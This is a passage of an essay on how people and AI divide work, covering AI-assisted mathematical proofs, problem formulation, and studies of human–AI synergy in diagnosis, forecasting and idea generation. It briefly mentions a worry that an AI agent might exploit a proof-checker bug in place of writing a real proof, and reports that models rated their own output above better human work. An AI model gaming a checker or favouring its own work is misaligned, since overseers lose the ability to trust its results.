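Johnson and colleagues applied the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Twenty-six teams each operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, attach a hose and drive a vehicle. DARPA limited communication with the robot to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for communicating more and came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The contest wasn't a controlled experiment, so the team may have won because its members were better engineers,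 whatever method they used.

The engineers first recorded the steps of a successful grasp of the hose as a script and had the robot replay it. This repeatedly failed because the robot couldn't verify its own grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. Next they let the operator preview each step, but any failure still meant starting again. Finally they let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs, only half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The engineers had run into the substitution problem, and they solved it without going back to manual control.

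They also kept a control method that was rarely used. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, and the other 1% by setting the robot's joints one by one. Without those few commands, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. A designer who gave each function only to its best performer would have removed the joint-by-joint control.

Coactive design can include formulation, as the first row of the table shows, but the method starts from a finished list of subtasks, so somebody must already have decided what the task is. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most complex activity involves reframing the problem repeatedly, and they suggest treating the negotiation of goals as a kind of mutual direction, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose the agent notices, while copying out the results, how many participants were taking sleeping pills,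 and says so. This is the kind of soft relationship they value. But if the physician then decides to study the pills first, he needs different trials and may need a different table.

### Attention, memory and reasoning

A more recent scheme divides up the thinking itself. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, are researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, MIT and other institutions. Their paper appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. It aims at what they call complementarity, where a team of people and AI does better than either could alone, and it builds on work about groups by Gupta and Woolley, in *Articulating the role of artificial intelligence in collective intelligence*, who describe how people with limited minds coordinate to produce a collective memory, attention and reasoning. Gonzalez and colleagues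 assign the parts roughly like this:

| Function | AI's part | People's part | In the vitamin D review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Scan constantly, filter, flag anomalies | Handle ambiguous or novel cases, redirect the group's focus | The agent watches for new trials, and the physician decides which ones matter |
| Memory | Store, retrieve, track who knows what and where facts came from | Check sources, add experience that nobody wrote down | The agent recalls last year's review, and the physician remembers why the clinic ignored it |
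| Reasoning | Clarify goals, bring out assumptions, check consistency, argue the other side | Judge values and context, question the AI's output, answer for the decision | The agent asks whether falls or fractures matter more, and the physician answers |

A fourth function, which they call meta-coordination, covers how the other three fit together. People design the team and specify who has the right to decide and when the AI must pass a case to a person. The AI keeps the procedure running and records it. In their loan approval example, the AI analyzes the data and scores the risk, while loan officers settle borderline cases and explain the decisions to applicants.

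This is the only one of these schemes that explicitly specifies who formulates the problem. People set the goals and constraints. The AI prompts them to clarify the goals and points out conflicts, and people then weigh the trade-offs and update the objectives. This corresponds to taking advice in the earlier clinic example, where the agent may raise the question about sleeping pills but the physician sets the new objective.

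Gonzalez and colleagues justify this mainly by responsibility, because AI systems can enforce rules and keep logs but can't be answerable for harm. That is a good reason for the physician to approve the question but a weaker one for expecting him to think of it, and it doesn't settle how much an agent should propose. They also say that the AI should act as an adviser with little independence where safety or values are at stake, but that elsewhere it may raise alerts or ask a team to reconsider its options.

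The paper reports no new experiment and says that much of the existing evidence for complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes, so its assignments are best read as proposals. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) observes that such frameworks mostly describe individuals and pairs, and uses network science to extend them to larger groups.

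### When the machine's abilities change

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, still has a short, traditional list of what people and machines each do well. It lists creativity, judgment and social intelligence as human strengths, and data processing, pattern recognition and tireless performance as AI strengths. In 1951, Fitts's group put both judgment and perceiving patterns on the human side. They also put storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts there, which Gonzalez and colleagues now assign to AI.

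Those entries took decades to change, but some now change within months. When Tack and colleagues kept changing the request during software tasks, GPT-5.1 failed every task, but GPT-5.5 solved most of them. A designer who had correctly rated GPT-5.1 red would have had to update the rating for GPT-5.5.

Broad entries can also be wrong from the start. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) describe current systems as having "jagged intelligence", meaning that they perform some tasks at a superhuman level but are brittle and fail at others. They argue that people are misled when they base their expectations of such systems on either predictable machines or human colleagues. An agent might read 39 of the physician's papers perfectly and misread a simple table in the last, so "copying out results" is too broad a category to rate reliably.

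Work can also move back toward people. Weiss describes a cycle, drawn from earlier management research, in which people work closely with an AI system until they understand a task well enough to automate it. When conditions change, the automated solution fails and they have to work closely with the system again. If a new vitamin D formulation came on the market, a review procedure that had run by itself for a year might need the physician's attention again.

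Gonzalez and colleagues recommend that teams regularly review what went wrong and adjust when the AI must hand a case to a person. The physician could do this with little effort by counting the errors he finds in his samples. If he finds none in 200 numbers from the current model, he can check fewer until the agent's developer replaces the model, then return to the larger sample. The robot team's example suggests that he should keep a way to check the numbers even if he rarely uses it.

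A rating is only one reason to give someone a task, however. The clinic may require a physician to decide what to tell patients because somebody has to answer for the advice, even if an agent would give better advice. Johnson and colleagues recognize both such rules and lack of capacity as sources of interdependence, but their colors show only capacity. A designer who relies only on the colors could therefore assign an agent a task that the clinic had deliberately reserved for a person.

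Even an accurate update to one rating can make others wrong. Suppose next year's agent copies out results perfectly, and the third row is correctly changed to green. The physician stops sampling the papers, so he no longer comes across the participants with sleeping pills. He is then less able to settle the question, but the table still shows his old rating for it.

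## Who does what in mathematics and science

The physician could list the subtasks of his vitamin D review in advance because reviews of that kind follow a routine. In original research, nobody knows beforehand which steps will lead to an answer, and researchers may find that they asked the wrong question. Still, somebody has to do at least five jobs: choose the question, find an approach, carry it out, check the result, and explain why it matters. Licklider expected computers to help mostly with carrying out the approach.

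In late 2026, AI systems did much more than that in work on three well-known open problems:

- The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.
- The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses held that nobody could substantially improve on the textbook methods for two basic computing problems. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both with an algorithm that Claude had discovered.
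- The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system that runs an unreleased Anthropic model.

| Job | Riemann hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths | Aaronson-Ambainis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge took it up | People posed it, but Claude was working on something else | Two computer scientists posed it |
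| Finding an approach | Alpöge and Claude | Claude | The research system |
| Carrying it out | Claude, for the most part | Claude, then Alman and Vassilevska Williams | The research system |
| Checking | Programs, after experts had vetted the statement | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, then a program | A program and human experts |
| Explaining | Mostly still to do | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Experts now understand the proof |

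### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge chose his question long before he had an AI system to work with. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he said after graduating from Harvard that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. In his announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, he writes that as a student he secretly planned to attempt it decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need.

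The approach goes back to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a function with a zero repeated many times at every solution. The function's total number of zeros, counting repeats, is limited, so the more times each zero is repeated, the fewer solutions there can be. Showing that a zero is repeated takes calculus, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

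Another company's AI system had already made progress on the problem. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes as an important stepping stone. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement that day and ends on November 16, less than six weeks later.

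Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints Alpöge's account of the next stage of the work. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says those ideas led "us" to replace the missing calculus with a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. Claude then suggested that, to study the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

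This is Alpöge's own account, and it is more reliable about his part than about Claude's. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warns that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The account also doesn't show how much his guidance mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) supposes that Alpöge's success reflects partly skill in steering AI and partly better models and more computing power.

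Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He released no written proof for human readers. Claude's draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee about 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

Computers therefore did the refereeing, but people still had to check that the claim written in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes that claim. In this case, the claim was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The communities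 certified the proof a day after its release.

They used several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Even so, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code.

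The vetted statement in Mathlib provides a definite test that a machine can apply, which is Simon's first condition for a well-structured problem. Alpöge and Claude could therefore use methods that neither fully understood at the time, and everyone else could still tell whether they had succeeded.

The test does not measure what mathematicians can learn from the proof. The prominent mathematician Terence Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, was more cautious, saying four days after the release that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Alpöge intends to write it up properly and expects others to simplify it greatly. unwire.hk's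 *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that within two days of the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explaining the proof's methods to other mathematicians.

### An algorithm found on the way to something else

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, nobody lowered either exponent. Researchers came to assume that nobody could, and used this assumption as evidence that many other problems are hard too.

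According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to investigate open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Nobody had asked Claude to test the assumption, but it found a faster algorithm, first for typical cases of that problem and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens (the word fragments language models write in) without any human input.

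Claude's algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices that is based on an identity by Arnold Schönhage. This identity happens to let the computer skip the steps that contribute only to unwanted parts of the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, so people had already found roughly the right approach but lacked the right identity to start from.

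Anthropic showed the researchers the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. They worked to understand and simplify it, and left out Claude's way of connecting it to the famous problems because previously published connections were enough. They also extended it to questions that arrive one at a time, which refuted parts of three further conjectures. They used Claude to help with the writing and to check details, but took full responsibility for the paper. An Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean only after they had worked through the argument themselves and finished writing.

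They also had to explain why the result matters, which is not obvious from the new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring the overhead of a more complicated method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that the result matters because the problems are linked. Researchers had spent years proving that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another, mainly to show that both were probably hard. One new algorithm now speeds up many of these problems at once. The paper ends with new questions, including which assumptions should replace the refuted ones and whether a computer can quickly tell if any three of n points lie on a line. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

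The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture also passed from a machine to human readers. It shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, the Lean certificate had to replace human reading.

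### Who formulated the problem

People had posed all three problems years before an AI system solved them. To find out how common this is, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, examined recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They distinguish three levels of AI involvement in formulating a problem, which the physician and his agent can illustrate:

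- **Human-formulated (F-0).** A person gives the system a target that is specific enough for it to start looking for a solution. The physician asks whether vitamin D supplements prevent falls in patients over 75.
- **AI-refined (F-1).** A person supplies a broad aim or a first question, and the system proposes something that materially changes the direction of the research. The agent points out that many participants were taking sleeping pills and proposes studying those instead, and the physician agrees.
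- **AI-originated (F-2).** A person names only a general field. The system identifies a question and makes a substantive case that it is new and important before anyone selects it. The physician asks what his clinic could usefully study, and the agent proposes and defends a question that he hadn't considered.

Whoever made the decisive formulation originated the problem, however old or difficult it is. An AI system that restates a person's question, suggests a close variant or supplies a motivation afterwards has not done this.

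All 24 entries in their table are F-0, with no example of the other two levels. Many concern conjectures that people had already published. For instance, GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to a roughly ten-year-old conjecture about adding random noise to a signal. Three groups using AI posted separate proofs of the Courtade-Kumar conjecture in September 2026. In another project, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. He steered the direction while AI agents developed the arguments, ran the checks and drafted the paper. He later said he did not fully understand the proof.

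The F-0 label can hide some formulating done along the way. After proving the Courtade-Kumar conjecture, Mahdavifar and Beirami investigated a broader version with AI help. They found that the expected pattern fails for outputs of eight or more bits. Their searches turned up no counterexample for two to seven bits, so they conjectured that the pattern holds there. People wrote that conjecture, but it took shape during the search, as Fourati and colleagues would expect of an emerging target. In the Riemann proof, the final target stayed the same, but Alpöge and Claude had to decide which intermediate statements to aim for. Claude's √X was one such proposal.

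Claude's work on 3SUM is also hard to classify. The hypotheses were old and written by people, which suggests F-0. But the employee had asked for better cryptographic constructions, and Claude changed the direction by attacking the assumption under them, which seems closer to F-1. Anthropic reported a milder case in August 2026. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked to try, but it improved a related bound. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

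These cases show that by late 2026 AI systems could do most of the work on a hard problem that people had already posed. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can pose good problems. A problem becomes famous only after people have worked on it for years, so a list of famous problems will contain almost none that an AI system originated. AI companies also have a reason to try their models on famous problems, since a success will be widely recognized.

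Most failures also go unreported. Anthropic's failed attempt in August became public because it had produced something worth reporting. Williams notes that OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October, but without the number of problems its models attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Nobody counts the questions that AI systems proposed and researchers discarded, either.

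Tian and Narayanan relied on what researchers disclosed, and they wonder whether authors would be willing to report that an AI system came up with their problem. Some authors may not know that it did, since the travel planners who used CoTrace had overlooked decisions their chatbot made in a single conversation, and a research project can last for months.

### What piles up

AI has sped up some of the five jobs much more than others. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck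 moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and they don't show where the extra hypotheses came from. An AI system may have suggested them, or the scientists may have used the time they saved to think of more. In either case, choosing which hypotheses to test now matters more, because a laboratory can test only some of them. Chemists have no equivalent of Lean that could check a hundred hypotheses overnight. In mathematics, where programs can check proofs, the unfinished work is mostly explanation. Tian and Narayanan expect that credit for discovery may come to matter less, and credit for formulating problems, verifying results and explaining them may matter more.

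An evaluation by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI models are still weak at some of those jobs. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

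On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. These weaknesses probably matter less in a proof, where a program rejects a bad first attempt and the main finding is the theorem. In an open-ended report, somebody has to notice when the first attempt is poor and decide what the reader most needs to know.

The appraisal covers one organization's work and one organization's standard. Epoch AI chose the tasks, so the appraisal didn't test whether the models could find a question worth asking. But it does bear on who should judge the answers, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A researcher who asks a model to choose between its draft and a colleague's may end up with the worse one.

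## When the pair does better than either alone

A researcher choosing between her own draft and a model's, or a doctor choosing between her own diagnosis and a computer's, gains from having both only if she can tell which is better. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than whichever of the two does better alone. *Complementarity* means that each partner gets some things right that the other gets wrong, which makes synergy possible. Some researchers, including Gonzalez and colleagues, use "complementarity" to mean synergy itself.

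Augmentation is the right measure for a hospital whose rules require a doctor to make every diagnosis. A hospital that could use the doctor, the AI system or both needs to measure synergy, because without it one of them working alone would do at least as well as the pair.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system look at the same 100 X-rays and say whether each shows a broken bone. She is right on 80 and the system is right on 85. Both are right on 70, so only she is right on 10 and only the system is right on 15. Both are wrong on the remaining 5.

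When they agree, they have nothing to settle, so the pair gets those 70 right and those 5 wrong. Everything else depends on the 25 disagreements. If the pair settles a share q of them correctly, its score is:

70 + 25q

The pair scores higher than the system's 85 only if q, the share of disagreements the radiologist settles correctly, is above 60%. It scores higher than her own 80 if q is above 40%, so she could settle every disagreement by tossing a coin and still average 82.5. That would be augmentation, even though it takes no judgment. If she always accepted the system's answer, q would be exactly 60% and the pair would score 85. To achieve synergy, she has to recognize some of the 10 cases where she is right without wrongly overruling the system on too many of the 15 where it is right.

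Suppose the hospital buys a better system, which is right on 97 of the X-rays. She and the system are both right on 79, and she alone is right on 1.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 80 |
| AI system alone | 85 | 97 |
| Both right | 70 | 79 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | 1 |
| Only the system right | 15 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Share of disagreements to settle correctly to beat the system | More than 60% | More than about 95% |
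| Best possible score for the pair | 95 | 98 |

If only the system is right on a cases and only the person is right on h cases, the pair must settle more than a/(a + h) of these disagreements correctly to do better than the system alone.

The same person can therefore help one system and hinder another. Suppose the radiologist overrules the system in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and in 20% of those where she is wrong. With the older system, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 3, so the pair scores 88. With the newer one, she corrects 0.6 errors on average and introduces 3.6, so the pair scores 94. The pair's score has gone up with no change in her judgment, but the pair used to beat the system alone by 3 points and now trails it by 3.

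This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the one fracture that only she notices is in a patient's neck, and the cases she spoils are bruised fingers that get a needless splint, the hospital may still want her to look. The calculation also assumes that the pair can only choose between two existing answers, which is why neither pair can score 100. Two partners who write a plan together can come up with something neither had thought of, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Researchers have much less evidence on whether such partners do better in practice.

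### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from the 74 papers that met this criterion, out of 5,126 published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 comparisons.

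The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the typical experiment showed augmentation without synergy, as with the radiologist using the newer system.

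The pair did worse than the better partner alone when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), but slightly better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Still, only 34 comparisons involved creating, and the interval for them runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating usually mixes parts that need insight with routine parts, such as filling in the details of an image, so each partner can do what it does well. In most of the decision tasks, both partners made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

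The result also depended on who was better at the task alone. Pairs did better than both partners when the person was the better one (+0.46) and worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). One experiment was repeated on several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was always 73% accurate. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the pair scored 69%, below the AI's 73%. People alone scored 81% at classifying birds, and the pair scored 90%.

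The arithmetic alone doesn't explain this lopsided result, since the pair's better member is just as hard to beat whether it is the radiologist or the system. The likely reason is that in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The better judge therefore settled disagreements only when that judge was the person.

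Those experiments mostly used AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with data up to October 26, 2026. This time AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong figures in the extracted data, but that sample was small, and the researchers' own checks were no larger.

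Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people using generative AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The remaining comparisons, more than 90% of the total, can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone.

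The loss looks larger than in 2024, as expected if AI systems had improved faster than people's ability to overrule them. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of its experiments probably used much weaker models than today's.

Pairs did somewhat better when the partners handled different parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their small average gain could easily have been due to chance. In the newer data, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. But it fits the argument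 for function allocation better than the usual arrangement, in which both partners do the whole task and one makes the final choice.

### Learning when to trust the system

The radiologist can overrule the system wisely only if she has learned where it goes wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn this. Most did not. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback.

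Berger and colleagues then compared the two kinds of study. Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers:

| | Synergy (g) | 95% interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since an explanation can make a wrong answer sound as convincing as a right one. A radiologist who learns the true diagnosis after each X-ray might discover that the system's reasoning is usually sound for wrists but not for ribs.

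The evidence is suggestive at best. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and rests on 24 comparisons. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the analysis compares studies that may also have differed in their tasks or participants. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues checked the other features recorded in the 2024 analysis, but they could not adjust for unrecorded features. They also looked at three studies with case-by-case data, in which participants learned to side with the better-performing AI only when they had useful signals to go on.

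Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer fairly soon. A radiologist may get it within days, from a surgeon or a second scan. Nobody can tell the clinic manager whether "fewer unfilled slots" was the correct objective, so learning from feedback would help a pair much less with formulating a problem than with answering a settled question. Even with perfect learning, the radiologist can't get above 98 with the newer system.

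### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Business forecasting has less of this feedback, because outcomes usually come long after decisions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested forecasts whose outcomes were known within weeks. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money for proposed products. Language models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise more. All the projects had started after the models' training ended, and the fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answers.

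The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking pooled from 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, lower than the model alone, which the researchers call an augmentation trap. In a university announcement by Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar says, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

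With only 30 projects, the numbers are rough. Even the gap between the best model and the best investor fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The ranking of the forecasters also depends on what a company wants. The managers ordered the full list badly, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. An investment fund that backs only a few projects would care more about the top picks than the full ranking.

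The experiment also removed two ways in which a person might have helped. Everybody read the same summary, so no investor could contribute something the model didn't know. The researchers also merged finished rankings by formula, so nobody questioned the model's reasoning or decided project by project whether to defer to it. Csaszar and colleagues accept that working together during the forecast might still produce gains. They suggest that people contribute most before and after the evaluation, by framing the right question, gathering the relevant information and acting on the forecast. That would make formulation one of the main human jobs, but the experiment didn't test this suggestion.

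*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of people working alone, people using AI, and AI systems alone. The average error was 14.7 for people without AI, 10.4 for people who delegated the forecast to an AI system, and 5.5 for AI systems alone. People who made a guess first and then used the AI to check it averaged 31.7, more than twice the error of people without AI. This is worrying because keeping a person "in the loop" often means working in roughly this way. But only nine people did so, and the paper grouped participants by how they used the AI, so people who were already poor forecasters may have been more likely to work this way. Among people working alone, those with more intellectual humility made smaller errors. Among those who used AI, general cognitive ability did not predict accuracy.

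### Building on each other's ideas

In all the studies so far in which someone combined two answers, both answers existed beforehand. Joint problem solving involves building on a partner's proposals, so experiments on developing ideas are closer to it.

The largest experiment took place at Procter & Gamble in 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 776 professionals, and the 2026 journal version covers 791, including 15 who didn't complete every survey. Participants spent a day developing product ideas for a real need in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the quality of the proposals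 without knowing which group each came from.

| Group | Gain in quality over a person alone without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it both proposed a similar mix. Adding a second person to one who already had AI made almost no difference to the average, but it may have helped produce outstanding work, since 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The difference between the two AI groups fell just short of statistical significance.

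The experiment also separated coming up with ideas from choosing among them. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and developed one. With AI, the ideas were better on average, but participants were worse at picking the best of their five. Pairs without AI picked it about half the time, and the groups with AI about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen by the groups with AI were still better, because those groups had better ideas to choose from. The paper suggests that they picked the best idea less often because a chatbot tends to affirm people's ideas where a colleague might object, or because people understand ideas less well when AI helped to write them. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that letting the AI choose wouldn't solve the problem.

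This is good evidence of augmentation, from experienced staff working on real needs. It can't establish synergy, because no group consisted of AI alone, and GPT-4 might have scored as well by itself. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the chatbot's sentences in their final proposals, while others kept none.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared AI working without people to pairs of people. The tasks were to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive employee parties and find ways for society to save water. In some runs, one copy of GPT-4 proposed an idea, and another criticized it and scored it out of 10. The first copy then revised the idea until it scored 10, which took about four exchanges on average. In other runs, two copies had identical roles, or a single copy gave one answer. The 102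 human pairs, recruited in December 2023, worked together in an online chatroom.

Trained judges rated 1,212 ideas. Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. A single copy of GPT-4 beat the human pairs on cafeteria food and parties, but only matched them on saving water. In that task, the broadest of the three, the AI pairs with separate proposer and critic roles also produced the most useful ideas.

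Luan and colleagues attribute the advantage of AI pairs to the exchange of ideas between them. But the single copy had only one attempt, while the pairs could revise. A single copy that revised its own idea four times might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage came from exchange or revision. It also had no group in which a person worked with AI, so it doesn't show whether adding a person to a pair of AI systems would have helped or hurt.

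*CommSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) examined how people and AI build on each other's ideas. In the study, 24 people, mostly design students, each spent 30 minutes designing toasters on a tablet with a chatbot. Half could only sketch. The other half could also speak while they drew, and the chatbot received a transcript along with the drawing. Without speech, the chatbot mistook a bus-shaped toaster for a real bus and a triangular one for a tent, so the designers had to explain their drawings before they could continue.

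The median rating of how well the chatbot was aligned with the designer was 6.0 out of 7 with speech and 3.5 without it. This was the only one of 13 ratings that differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also classified how each idea developed. Shaping the idea together with the AI was the most common pattern for 4 of the 12 people who could speak and 1 of the 12 who could only sketch. In one case, a participant drew a freezer with a toaster on top and asked how to integrate them better. The chatbot suggested an insulated compartment and a way to manage the heat, and the participant asked for a prototype that included these ideas. The results suggest that sharing more context leads to more common ground and perhaps more joint work, although the difference between 4 and 1 people could easily be chance. Nobody independently judged the toasters, so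 the study doesn't show whether the designs were better.

In *Towards AI as Colleagues*, Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had 20 people develop ideas both with a single chatbot and with a group of AI characters that had different professional backgrounds and responded to one another. People rated their results as better and more original when they worked with the group. Self-ratings are weak evidence of quality, though. At Procter & Gamble, people using AI produced better proposals than people working alone without it, but were less likely to expect their proposals to rank in the top tenth.

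| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Who judged the results |
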